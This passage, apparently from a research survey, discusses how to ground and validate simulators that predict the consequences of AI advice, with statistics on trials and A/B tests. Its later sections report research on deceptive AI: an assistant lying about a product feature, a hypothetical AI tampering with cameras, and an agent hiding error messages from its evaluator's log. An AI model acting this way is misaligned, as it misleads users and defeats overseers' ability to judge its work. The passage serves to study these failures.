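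Code can also pass every test and still be wrong in situations that decide the outcome. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a game program that lacked one tiebreak rule. The rule decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent players. The program was 100% accurate when checked on random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the situations that came up in planning. But an agent that planned with it won 40.4% of games, compared with 49.5% for an agent with the correct rules.

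The expected harm from such a gap is

cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N,

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the check. With r = 2.5%, a check of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a check of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. Showing the language model more examples did not lead it to infer the rule. Better-chosen tests can help. In a second game, a program passed a check of 2,000 random games but lost every real one, and replacing a single random game with one by a competent player exposed the error.

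A budget program might similarly omit the rule that a lender can take someone's house if a company fails. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) accepts a program only if it has the right format and runs without breaking stated constraints. A second model can optionally review the program as well. A program without the house rule could pass the first two checks. An assistant trained against it would learn to recommend risky loans, because the program would leave out the possible loss of the house.

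### Handing the prediction to a domain model

For some questions, experts have already built a model. A tax calculator computes a tax bill from income and family circumstances, an epidemic model projects future cases from infection rates, and a drug-interaction database lists the known dangers of combining particular medicines. The language model only translates the user's situation into inputs and the result back into words. It no longer has to rely on its own predictions of how the tax system or a disease works, but it can still choose the wrong tool or enter the wrong facts. If it chooses the right tool 95% of the time and gets each of eight inputs right 98% of the time, and these errors are independent, even a flawless calculator returns the right answer in only 81% of cases.

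Such errors are easy to miss because the answer looks exact. A US tax calculator gives someone in Germany a figure to the cent, but the figure is wrong because it is based on US rules. A search of a drug database won't show interactions with a supplement that the user forgot to mention, and a missing entry may only mean that nobody has studied the combination.

A wrong model can fit the data well. The SIR epidemic model divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered, and assumes that recovered people stay immune. If immunity to a disease fades, the model may match the first wave and then wrongly predict that the disease will die out.

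*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model's general knowledge with data to build simulators. The language model proposes the simulator's structure, such as a hospital with separate modules for arrivals, beds and discharges. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers until the simulation matches real records. The language model receives a summary of the remaining mismatches and revises the structure, and the cycle repeats. One of the fitting methods also estimates how uncertain the numbers are, but Holt and colleagues warn that these estimates assume the structure is correct.

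In the start-up records, for example, a model that leaves out savings would fit the 86% success rate of past joiners perfectly. With 10,000 joiners, its 95% interval would run from about 85.3% to 86.7%, far above the 70% success rate that applies to the people now asking.

A language model may add nothing to the prediction itself where a good domain model exists. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. Developers should therefore check whether a simulator predicts better when the language model adjusts the domain model's answer or passes it on unchanged.

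### Training on correct predictions

Developers can also change the language model itself. In outcome training, the model predicts what will happen and receives a reward based on what did happen. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLVR-World*, using the text games from ByteSized32-State-Prediction. They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate a larger model's answers, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the whole prediction was correct and 0 otherwise.

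| Model | Nothing changed | Something changed | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| With reinforcement learning | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| With a reward tailored to the task | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Reinforcement learning with the simple reward added 34.7 points where the action left the game unchanged, but only 8.9 where it changed something. The tailored reward added another 10 points where nothing changed and less than one point where something did. Gains where something changed matter more for advice, because advice is valuable only if it changes something. A simulator that always predicted no change would give every piece of advice the same value. The percentages imply that nothing changed in about 59% of cases, so such a simulator would still score about 59% overall, slightly more than the model trained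 with the simple reward.

Rewarding a model only for predicting changes avoids this problem. For web pages, Wu and colleagues compared the model's list of predicted changes with the real list, so a model that predicted no changes received no reward. The F1 score for predicted changes, which penalizes both missed and invented changes, rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. An agent that used the simulator to choose its actions improved less, completing 14.3% of tasks, up from 12.1%.

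### Training on real events

A model can also be trained on questions about real events instead of games. It gives a probability and, once the outcome is known, receives a reward of one minus its Brier score. Over many questions, the reward is highest when the model gives the true probabilities. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B this way. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it outperformed a Qwen model seven times its size.

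*AlphaBet* trains a model to search for evidence and make forecasts at several dates before each event is decided. Training on 1,028 events lowered GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626. The model improved at both finding evidence and using it.

However, the training algorithm GRPO can distort the probabilities because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If rewards vary twice as much when the answer is no as when it is yes, this division halves the relative influence of the "no" cases. For an event with a true probability of 70%, training would then push the model's prediction toward 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15) = 82%. *AlphaBet* leaves out the division for this reason.

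Better calibration does not always make forecasts informative. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and cut its calibration error by 31%. Without access to market prices, it had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either model. The questions were hard, since the researchers excluded any with market prices that suggested a nearly settled outcome. Afifi and colleagues also cite work by Jeen and colleagues in which training raised a forecasting score by 7 points when the prompt included research and by 3 when it did not. Training on outcomes therefore seems to work best with retrieval.

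Training a model on real outcomes requires outcomes that arrive quickly. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a daily cycle in which a model forecasts events due the next day and is trained on the results the following evening. Questions whose answers haven't appeared by then are discarded. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains only on questions that are still open when the model searches, so the model cannot look up the answers. The results of career changes arrive far too slowly for a daily cycle.

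Most of these questions are also about what will happen, rather than what an action would change. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) comes closer to the problem of advice, because it rewards a model for predicting how much a rewritten piece of code will speed up a program, as measured on hardware. But the training examples include only code that ran successfully, so the model isn't trained to predict which changes will fail. Career records would have a similar gap if people whose start-ups failed stopped answering surveys.

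Training on outcomes can even push a simulator away from the answer needed for advice. If the records don't mention savings, the best forecast for past joiners is 86%, with an expected Brier score of 0.120. A simulator that gave 70%, the correct figure for the people now asking, would get a worse score of 0.146 on those records, so training would penalize the correct figure.

### What each method could fix in the start-up example

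The simulator that valued the advice at 5.5 needs two corrections. Retrieval could correct its acceptance rate by supplying a reliable study showing that 60% of people accept such advice. A program that correctly modeled the loan secured on the house, with a good estimate of how often companies fail, would add the severe loss that the simulator left out.

| Method | Whether the person joins, P(a \| m) | What happens if they do, P(o \| a) | How good that is for them, U(o) |
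|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Studies of how often people follow advice | Company news, failure rates, similar cases | Priorities the person has written down |
| Code | Little | Savings, debts, contract terms | Little |
| Domain model | Little, unless one exists for this kind of decision | Taxes, benefits, company survival | After-tax income, but not its importance to the person |
| Outcome training | Records of what people did after advice | Records of results, ideally from experiments | Later ratings by the people affected |

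The last column is the hardest to ground. A program can calculate that someone would lose $200,000, but no calculation shows whether that is 20 or 200 times as bad for them as an ordinary loss.

### Where no record exists

All four methods depend on what people have already recorded or worked out. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the Brier score improved by 0.071 from one forecast to the next when the most new evidence had appeared, but by only 0.007 when the least had. The researchers had chosen events that their news archive covered well. There may be no record of what happens when a nurse with two children joins a particular four-person company. In that case, retrieval finds only loosely similar cases, a program lacks the rules that matter, and neither a domain model nor outcome training has relevant data, so the simulator has to use the language model's own guess.

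A partly grounded simulation can hide this. It might calculate the nurse's after-tax salary exactly but guess the chance that the job works out. In the original example, a gain is worth 10 and an ordinary loss −5, so overestimating the chance of success by 16 percentage points adds 0.16 × 15 = 2.4 to the estimated value of joining. That error is two thirds of the true value, 3.6. Developers could have the simulator label each number as recorded, calculated or guessed, and test whether its ranking of the advice changes when the guesses change.

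## Checking simulated outcomes against real ones

A simulator built on good data can still be wrong about the effects of advice, so developers have to check its predictions by giving people the advice and seeing what happens. Companies check website changes with A/B tests, in which they show each visitor either the old or the new version at random and compare the results. The same design works for advice, but the results take much longer to arrive.

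### A validation study, step by step

Suppose developers want to know whether a simulator can correctly compare two career assistants, A and B. They first fix the simulator's model, prompt and number of rollouts. Then they collect questions from people who need career advice. For each person, they record two predictions of what the person will do and how it will turn out, one for each assistant's answer.

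The developers have to record all this before anyone receives an answer, because researchers who already have the outcomes can adjust the prompt until the predictions fit. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) shows how much a result can change when the rules are fixed first. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, had a panel of Gemini 3 Flash judges predict the winners of real A/B tests from screenshots. It measured agreement with the real winners using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the tests used to develop the method, unanimous verdicts had a kappa of 0.35. The company then fixed its rules and predicted 109 tests it had held back, and kappa fell to −0.10. The panel was unanimous on only 33 of these tests, which is too few to prove that the method fails, but the drop leaves much less reason to trust the first result.

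Next, the developers assign people to A or B at random, so that differences in savings don't bias the comparison. People who ignore the advice stay in their original group, since the value of advice depends partly on how many people follow it. Both answers must be ones a responsible adviser could give, so the study can't test a simulator's predictions about advice that looks clearly harmful.

After a few months, the developers ask people what they did, and after a year or more, they ask how it turned out. Collecting both answers helps show whether the simulator wrongly predicted the decision, P(a | m), or its result, P(o | a).

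### What to compare

The easiest check is whether the average outcome is right. A simulator can pass it and still rank the assistants in the wrong order, as in this invented example with a third assistant, C:

| People who did well | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In reality | 60% | 65% | 70% | 65% |
| In simulation | 68% | 65% | 62% | 65% |

The simulation ranks the best assistant last, even though its average is exactly right and no figure is off by more than 8 points. A calibration check that pooled all forecasts between 60% and 70% would not reveal this error, but the correlation that robotics engineers use to compare simulated and real scores would be −1. Developers who trained against this simulator would reward the kind of advice that A gives.

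*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* tested four open models on two vaccination trials. The researchers trained the models on a pilot, a random fifth of each trial, and had them predict the rest. More than 80% of the predicted vaccination rates were within sampling error of the real ones. But in the Swedish trial, paying people 200 kronor raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 percentage points, while the models trained only on the pilot predicted an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points. They had largely copied the pilot, where the difference happened to be 1.6 points.

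Checking individual predictions would not have exposed this. The researchers calculate that an effect of 5 points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. In the climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated, errors in individual answers and errors in predicted effects had a correlation of only 0.10 across countries.

A validation study therefore has to compare differences between pieces of advice and test the simulator against a simple forecast. In Sweden, the pilot-trained models had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points over five treatments, while predicting no effect for any treatment gave an error of 2.3. Sampling noise in the real results could alone produce an error of up to 3.5, so the trial was too small to show whether the models had learned anything about the effects. Developers can also hide the advice from the simulator, as Koyun hid the treatment, to measure how much its accuracy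 depends on the advice.

### Simulated and real A/B tests

Companies have many real A/B tests to compare with simulations. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) used 50 online shops on Shopify that had tested a new design on real visitors. For each shop, 600 simulated shoppers with profiles based on its browsing records browsed the live site. In 77% of shops (95% interval 66% to 87%), the simulation correctly predicted whether the new design would make people more or less likely to add something to their cart. The correlation between the simulated and real changes was 0.55. Simulated shoppers with no profile, only a product to look for, predicted the direction correctly in 51% of shops, no better than chance.

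In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 935 customers who rated marketing designs from 1 to 10. When each simulated customer compared the two versions side by side, the ratings correctly predicted which version did better in 75% of 20 tests that measured clicks and 80% of 20 that measured subscriptions. When the customers rated each version separately, the figures were 40% and 45%. An earlier system, SimAB, matched the results of 67% of 47 real tests.

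The drop with separate ratings is a concern for consequence simulators, which usually simulate the outcome of each piece of advice separately. But with 20 tests per measure, each percentage has a standard error of about 10 points. Rating a design is also a different task from simulating what someone does. The researchers left out tests without a clear result, which probably made the task easier.

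Squoosh's results were much weaker. On 330 real tests, the panel's kappa was 0.14, barely above chance. On the tests with a statistically significant winner, it was 0.11 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.26). Fifteen human experts also scored at about chance.

Dooskin also explains why accuracy percentages can mislead. Companies test changes they expect to work, and published collections overrepresent successes, so always choosing the new version is right about 75% to 85% of the time in these collections. On the 33 unanimous verdicts, the panel was right 76% of the time, but always choosing the new version would have been right 94% of the time. Shopify's 77% could be inflated in the same way, but a constant guess could not produce a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the changes.

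Simulators can agree with each other and still predict real outcomes poorly. Squoosh's judges agreed closely even when they used different models or prompts, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, but their agreement with real outcomes was only about 0.2. For now, simulation seems most useful for deciding what to test on people, and Zhu and colleagues recommend the same use for group experiments.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

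Some people never answer the follow-up questions, and they may differ from those who do. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving each answer a weight of 1 divided by the probability that the person would respond. Suppose 200 people join start-ups on an assistant's advice. As before, joining works out for 90% of people with savings and 50% of people without, but people with savings are three times as likely to answer.

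| | People | Answers | Successes reported | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 100 | 90 | 81 | 1.11 | 90 |
| Without savings | 100 | 30 | 15 | 3.33 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 96 | | 140 |

Of the 120 people who answered, 96 did well, or 80%. Weighting their answers gives the correct figure, 140 of 200, or 70%. Without the weights, a simulator that predicted 80% would look perfect.

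The same method can be used when nobody receives both pieces of advice. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) describes an experiment that made randomly chosen scientific papers free to read. In the journal *Science*, 12% of the papers were made free, so each of those stands for about eight papers. If 20% of people receive an assistant's advice and 30% of those answer, each answer has a weight of 1/(0.2 × 0.3), or about 17. Weights this large make the estimate noisy because a few people can change it a lot.

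Weighting works only if the developers know what makes people answer. Suppose that, among people without savings, 40% of those who did well answer but only 20% of those who did badly do. The developers would still get 30 answers, but 20 would come from people who did well, and the weighted estimate would be 78% instead of 70%. The developers could not detect this error from the answers alone. Official records can avoid the problem when they exist. The vaccination trials, for example, took their outcomes from administrative records, but there are no such records of whether people regret changing jobs.

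### How many people a study needs

The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference to detect, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For d = 0.1, n is about 1,570. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, this is enough to detect a difference of $3,000 a year.

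Comparing two assistants therefore requires about 3,140 people, before any statistical adjustment for their backgrounds, while the UK advice trial had 2,302 in total. If only 70% answer the follow-up, the developers need to recruit nearly 4,500. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people.

Large errors about rare harms are easier to find. Suppose a simulator estimates a 0.2% chance of ruin when the real chance is 2%. Among 500 people who accept the advice, that estimate implies one case of ruin, but about ten would occur. A study of those people would have a 97% chance of finding at least five cases. If the simulator were right, that chance would be less than 1%. Comparing two assistants is harder. If one leads to ruin in 1% of cases and the other in 2%, a study needs about 2,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

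Whether a study is worth its cost depends on how many people will use the assistant. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, write the total expected cost as

n × c + N × ℓ × P(n),

where n is now the total number of people in the study, c the cost per person, N the number of later users, ℓ the loss to each user from a wrong choice, and P(n) the chance that the estimate is wrong by enough to matter. Suppose a study of 3,140 people costs $50 per person, or $157,000, and the assistant will have a million users. If choosing the worse assistant costs each user $1, the study pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a wrong choice by at least 16 percentage points. If it costs each user $10, a reduction of 1.6 points is enough.

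### Correcting many simulated outcomes with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of real outcomes with a large number of predictions. In its simplest form,

estimate = average prediction for people without real outcomes + average of (real outcome − prediction) for people with real outcomes.

Suppose a simulator predicts success for 78% of 10,000 people. The developers follow up 500 others, chosen at random from the same population. The simulator predicted success for 77% of them, but only 69% succeeded, so its prediction was 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 78% gives an estimate of 70% for everyone. This estimate is right on average, however biased the simulator is, because the follow-up measures the bias and the correction subtracts it.

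The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions separate people who do well from people who do badly. With the best weight on the predictions, the real sample is worth

1 / (1 − s × ρ²)

times its actual size. Here s is the share of people without real outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between predicted and real outcomes after taking into account the background facts already in the analysis. If almost everyone lacks a real outcome, s is close to 1:

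| Correlation ρ | Real sample is worth | People with real outcomes needed instead of 1,570 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% more | 1,510 |
| 0.4 | 19% more | 1,320 |
| 0.6 | 56% more | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 178% more | 570 |

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* tested a version of this method. In Sweden, the pilot-trained models had correlations of 0.29 to 0.39, and the best gain was 15%, or about 250 more people in a sample of 1,657. An ordinary regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination did almost as well. GPT-4o predicted vaccination rates badly, but its predictions still produced gains of 6% to 11% because they ranked people roughly correctly.

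When the researchers also replaced each predicted probability with a single yes or no drawn from it, the average gain for the pilot-trained models fell from 10% to 2%. A simulator that writes one story per person would lose information in the same way, so developers should average many rollouts into a probability.

In Ghana, the researchers could not distinguish any gain from zero. People in the same village tended to make the same choice about vaccination, and the profiles contained little information about which villages would vaccinate. Spreading the same number of participants over all the villages instead of 45 would have reduced the standard error by 31% to 41%, far more than using the language model did.

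Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, developed a method called CALM for using predictions within a randomized trial. To estimate the average outcome of one treatment, CALM starts from a standard estimate based on facts such as age and education. For each person, it then adds

(1 − T/e) × w × (prediction − average prediction for similar people),

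where T is 1 if the person received the treatment and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability of receiving it. If e is one half, the first factor is −1 for people who received the treatment and +1 for everyone else. Chance decides who is in which group, so the added terms cancel out on average even if the predictions are bad. If the predictions are good, the terms offset accidental differences between the groups. The weight w is large for kinds of people whose outcomes the model predicts well and close to zero for the rest.

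Ruan and colleagues applied CALM to a trial of smartphone apps for depression, in which participants had written down why they wanted to take part. CALM gave narrower confidence intervals than the standard method. It also detected a benefit among Hispanic women that the standard method missed, although a result in one subgroup could be due to chance.

They also showed that careless use of predictions can bias a trial's results. In simulated trials, they put examples of real participants and their outcomes into the prompt, then treated the model's predictions as ordinary background facts. This biased the estimated effects, and adding more examples made the bias worse. The bias probably arose because the trial's outcomes were used twice. CALM avoids this by averaging predictions over many random sets of examples and using separate data for different steps.

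Lowe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to measure the gains in three older studies. When they asked it directly which defendants in a US court would be arrested again, it predicted that none would. They therefore showed it two people or papers at a time, asked which would have the higher outcome, and counted how often it chose each one. For citations of papers in *Science*, adding these counts and similar ratings of the papers' qualities helped as much as having nearly 50% more papers. The gain was 3% for algebra scores, and there was none for repeat arrests.

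The model had the papers' titles and abstracts, which the original analysis had not used. The algebra study already had a good predictor, an earlier test score. For defendants, the model relied on past arrests, which did not predict new ones in this sample. The papers date from 2007, so the model could also have memorized which became famous, but two small checks found no sign of this. Conversations about careers also contain a lot of text, so a simulator might add useful information there. It would have to predict from what the person wrote before receiving the advice, because predictions that depend on which advice each person received could bias the result.

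### When a validation result expires

These methods need real outcomes for the advice that developers want to evaluate. Persson and colleagues study an approach that instead learns from past experiments how simulated outcomes relate to real ones, then applies that relationship to new simulations. For this to work, the simulated outcome and the background facts must together capture everything about how the treatment affects the real outcome, and the relationship between simulated and real outcomes must stay the same.

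A test of the approach used 417 real headline experiments from the website Upworthy, each comparing a headline phrased as a question with one that was not. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions put the drop at 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect. The two best correction methods put it at 0.079 and 0.072 points, about two thirds of the real effect. The remaining gap was within sampling error, so the correction may have worked fully or only partly.

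Even a correction that worked for every past experiment could fail for a new treatment, because the treatment may affect people in ways the simulated outcome does not capture. Koyun calibrated limits on a simulator's error using earlier clinical trials and found that they did not hold for later ones. In Ghana, the pilot-trained models had mostly memorized which pilot villages vaccinated. They would have looked accurate in any test that reused those villages, but they predicted poorly for other villages.

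Training an assistant creates the same difficulty because it changes the advice. If 2% of last year's answers recommended borrowing money, a study with 1,570 people per group would include only about 31 people who received that advice. That is too few to check an assistant that now recommends borrowing in 30% of its answers.

Developers could keep a small randomized study running and each month add people who receive the current assistant's advice. They would learn within weeks whether people act on the advice as predicted. But one-year outcomes would always come from advice given by a version of the assistant that is at least a year old.

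Using early results to predict later ones would shorten the wait, but Persson and colleagues warn that this adds another set of assumptions. The simulator has to predict the early results correctly, and those results have to predict the later ones. In the earlier loan example, a study that stopped after 12 months, before the repayments began, would make the simulator's wrong prediction look correct.

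None of the studies described here has compared simulated long-run outcomes of AI advice with real ones. The UK advice trial measured real outcomes for two to three weeks but did not simulate them. The television-shop study compared simulated customers with real ones, but participants learned the outcome of their purchase within the same session.

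## Whether simulated feedback removes evaluator error or moves it

Until developers can compare simulated outcomes with real long-run ones, the case for simulated feedback rests largely on an argument about incentives. An assistant trained on immediate ratings gets higher ratings by making people too hopeful. Liang and colleagues argue that a consequence simulator removes this incentive, even if the simulator makes mistakes. The opposing view is that the error only moves from the evaluator to the simulator, where the assistant can still exploit it.

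### The argument that simulation removes the error

Write z for the person's state of mind after the conversation and s for the facts about the world. EU(s, z) is the expected utility if those facts hold and the person acts as someone in that state of mind would. In simplified form, Liang and colleagues define two values:

foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σₛ w(s) × EU(s, z)

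Here b is the person's own probability for each set of facts, and w is the simulator's. The assistant's words can change b, but developers can stop them from changing w by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

In the television shop, the assistant falsely claimed that Option B, at $1,010, had 8K resolution. Option C really had it, for $1,438. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the values follow from the shop's formula for true utility:

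| Who estimates the value | Chance that B has 8K | Value of buying B | Value of buying C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who believes the claim | 90% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Accurate simulator | 0% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulator with a moderate error | 30% | −0.40 | 0.91 |
| Simulator with a large error | 90% | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The false claim makes B look better to the customer but doesn't change the simulator's estimate, and even a moderately inaccurate simulator favors C. Liang and colleagues conclude that the simulator's inaccuracies give the assistant no incentive to mislead people. They also expect the method to improve as models become more capable, because the simulator needs to predict well but doesn't need to share human values.

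Their theory adds that longer hindsight brings feedback closer to the ideal. Let D be the difference in total reward between two courses of events, and let c be the bound given earlier for an evaluator who sees N steps of consequences. The probability that the evaluator prefers the better course then lies between

σ(β × (D − c)) and σ(β × (D + c)),

where σ is the logistic function and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the higher reward. Take β = 1, γ = 0.9, rewards from 0 to 1, and D = 1. An evaluator who saw everything would prefer the better course 73% of the time. With 20 steps of hindsight the range is 48% to 89%, and with 50 steps it is 72% to 74%. With no hindsight, which Liang and colleagues equate with ordinary RLHF, the range runs from almost 0% to almost 100%.

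### The test with a weaker simulator

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the method needs a good simulator. They trained Llama-2-7B with PPO and replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own, much weaker model.

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
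| Hindsight, larger model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The weaker simulator achieved most of the improvement, and the gap between 0.12 and 0.18 could be noise. Hindsight training also seems to have made assistants more truthful on tasks other than shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 accuracy before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight training.

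The simulator comparison proves less if the simulator had the shop's product table, because it then only had to look up one entry. Liang and colleagues print their prompts for the customer's decision, the satisfaction rating and the comparison of shops, but not a prompt for the outcome, so it is unclear whether the simulator had the table. It probably did, because they gave each feature a positive, negative or unspecified description regardless of what real televisions are like, so general knowledge about televisions would not have helped.

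Mistakes in reading a table are also likely to be fairly harmless. Suppose a simulator gets 20% of outcomes wrong, whichever item the customer bought. A good purchase then appears to succeed 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. The difference shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60, but the good purchase still gets the higher score. Such errors slow training but do not change which advice it favors. A simulator of career advice is more likely to err in one direction, for example by overrating every fast-growing start-up, and the shop experiment did not test that kind of error.

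### Where the independence argument breaks down

The last row of the television table shows how a simulator's error can reward a lie. If the simulator assigns a 90% probability to B having 8K, it rates B above C. An honest assistant would say that B's listing gives no resolution, and many customers would then choose C. An assistant that claims B has 8K would persuade more of them to buy B and earn a higher score, even though the simulator receives none of the conversation.

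This happens because the person's decision has to depend on the advice. Advice that changed nobody's actions would have no value, so both formulas include the state of mind z. Keeping the conversation out of the outcome prediction prevents the assistant from using it to raise the simulator's estimate for a given action, but the assistant can still persuade people to take actions that the simulator already overrates.

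An assistant can also score higher because of the simulator's errors without saying anything false. If the simulator overrates one kind of plan, training makes honest recommendations of that plan more common, as it did with the overrated purchases in the simulated web shop.

In RLHS, the evaluator compares whole conversations along with their outcomes, so the assistant's confident or friendly manner can still affect the rating. Developers could prevent this by showing the evaluator only the outcomes, but they would then lose information about rude or confusing service.

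Longer hindsight does not correct errors in the simulated steps. Suppose the simulator can misstate the difference in reward between two courses of events by up to 0.1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the total error can grow toward 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 as the simulation gets longer. In the example with D = 1, the probability of preferring the better course could be anywhere from 50% to 88%, even with unlimited hindsight.

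### When an accurate prediction looks better than it is

Evaluators can approve a bad plan even when the simulator predicts correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they like best. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, as predicted.

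A better prediction model would not solve this problem, so there is less reason to expect simulated feedback to improve as models do. A rollout of career advice might correctly show a higher salary and a promotion but omit a loan secured on the person's house. More detailed rollouts would help, just as more cameras would help protect the diamond, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on extra sensors because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around them all.

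"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes training a "reporter" that uses the prediction model's internal calculations to answer questions, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People can check the answers only in simple cases, and two very different reporters could pass those checks. The "direct translator" reports what the calculations imply, while the "human simulator" gives the answer a person would give after watching a video of the vault. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so training might produce either. If people make mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator fits those examples better.

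The problem is still unsolved. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about an idealized AI system that earns the highest possible reward however its situation changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, the system will always give the answers the evaluator considers correct, even where they differ from its own best guess. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training that selects only for performance may still produce a system that copies the evaluator. For example, a model trained on an engineer's correct verdicts about simple code might learn to predict the engineer's verdicts, including mistaken ones about code with subtle faults.

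These theorems allow the evaluator to be automated, so they still apply when a consequence simulator replaces a person. A system trained to answer factual questions would then learn to say what the simulator would accept. However, the theorems assume a model more capable than any real one, and the result for perfect feedback shows only that the failure is possible. They also concern answers to factual questions, whereas the consequences of advice depend on how people act.

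### Evaluators who see part of the outcome

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an assistant learns when evaluators see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log, from which the agent can discard error messages. If a program is missing from the log, the agent may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed and the agent hid the error. If the evaluator considers hidden errors unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide them.

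Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to the evaluator with the policy that is actually best. They prove that if neither policy is best by the other's standard, and a given course of events always looks the same to the evaluator, the policy that looks best must have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more than the actual best policy. In "overjustification", it reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it, but makes the real result worse. For instance, an agent might fill the log with unwanted detail to show that an installation worked.

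Both faults can occur with simulated outcomes. In this invented example, the rollout reports income but omits debt and free time:

| Choice | Advice | Value visible in the rollout | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to join a start-up | Take out a loan | 6 | 1 |
| | Avoid borrowing | 3 | 3 |
| Which job to take | Long hours | 4 | 4 |
| | Part-time work | 2 | 6 |

Training would favor the loan, which is deceptive inflation, and the job with long hours, which is overjustification because all its benefits are visible. The simulator has predicted everything in the rollout correctly.

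Liang and colleagues distinguish their work from Lang and colleagues' work on this problem, which does not consider what happens to the user after the interaction. But an evaluator's view of a simulated outcome can also be incomplete, as it was for the customer who unknowingly overpaid for a dishwasher.

One remedy is to account for what the evaluator could see. When Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's exact beliefs into the training method, the method found the best policy in three of four small tests, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback contained too little information to identify the right reward. To apply this to a consequence simulator, developers would need to know what evaluators assume about everything a rollout leaves out, and those assumptions probably differ from person to person.

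### Why moving the error can still be an improvement

A simulator's errors may do less harm than the evaluator errors they replace. In the shop, even the weaker simulator produced an assistant with positive true utility, and the study with real participants also favored hindsight training. People who have just heard a persuasive recommendation are poorly placed to judge it, so a simulator can be quite inaccurate and still give better feedback.

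Errors in a simulator are also easier to study than errors in people's expectations. Developers can run the same simulator on thousands of recorded cases, change one detail and run it again. People are harder to retest because someone who already knows the outcome can't form a fresh impression of the case.

Comparing simulators can show where an error matters. In Suh and colleagues' tests on real requests, the assistant trained with a simulator based on real messages met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with a role-playing simulator, and 10.2 points more in editing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. The researchers also ran a similar pair of assistants in longer simulated conversations. The gap between them grew with each turn when the simulator trained on real messages played the user, but stayed about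 the same when a role-playing simulator did. A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have missed the growing gap.

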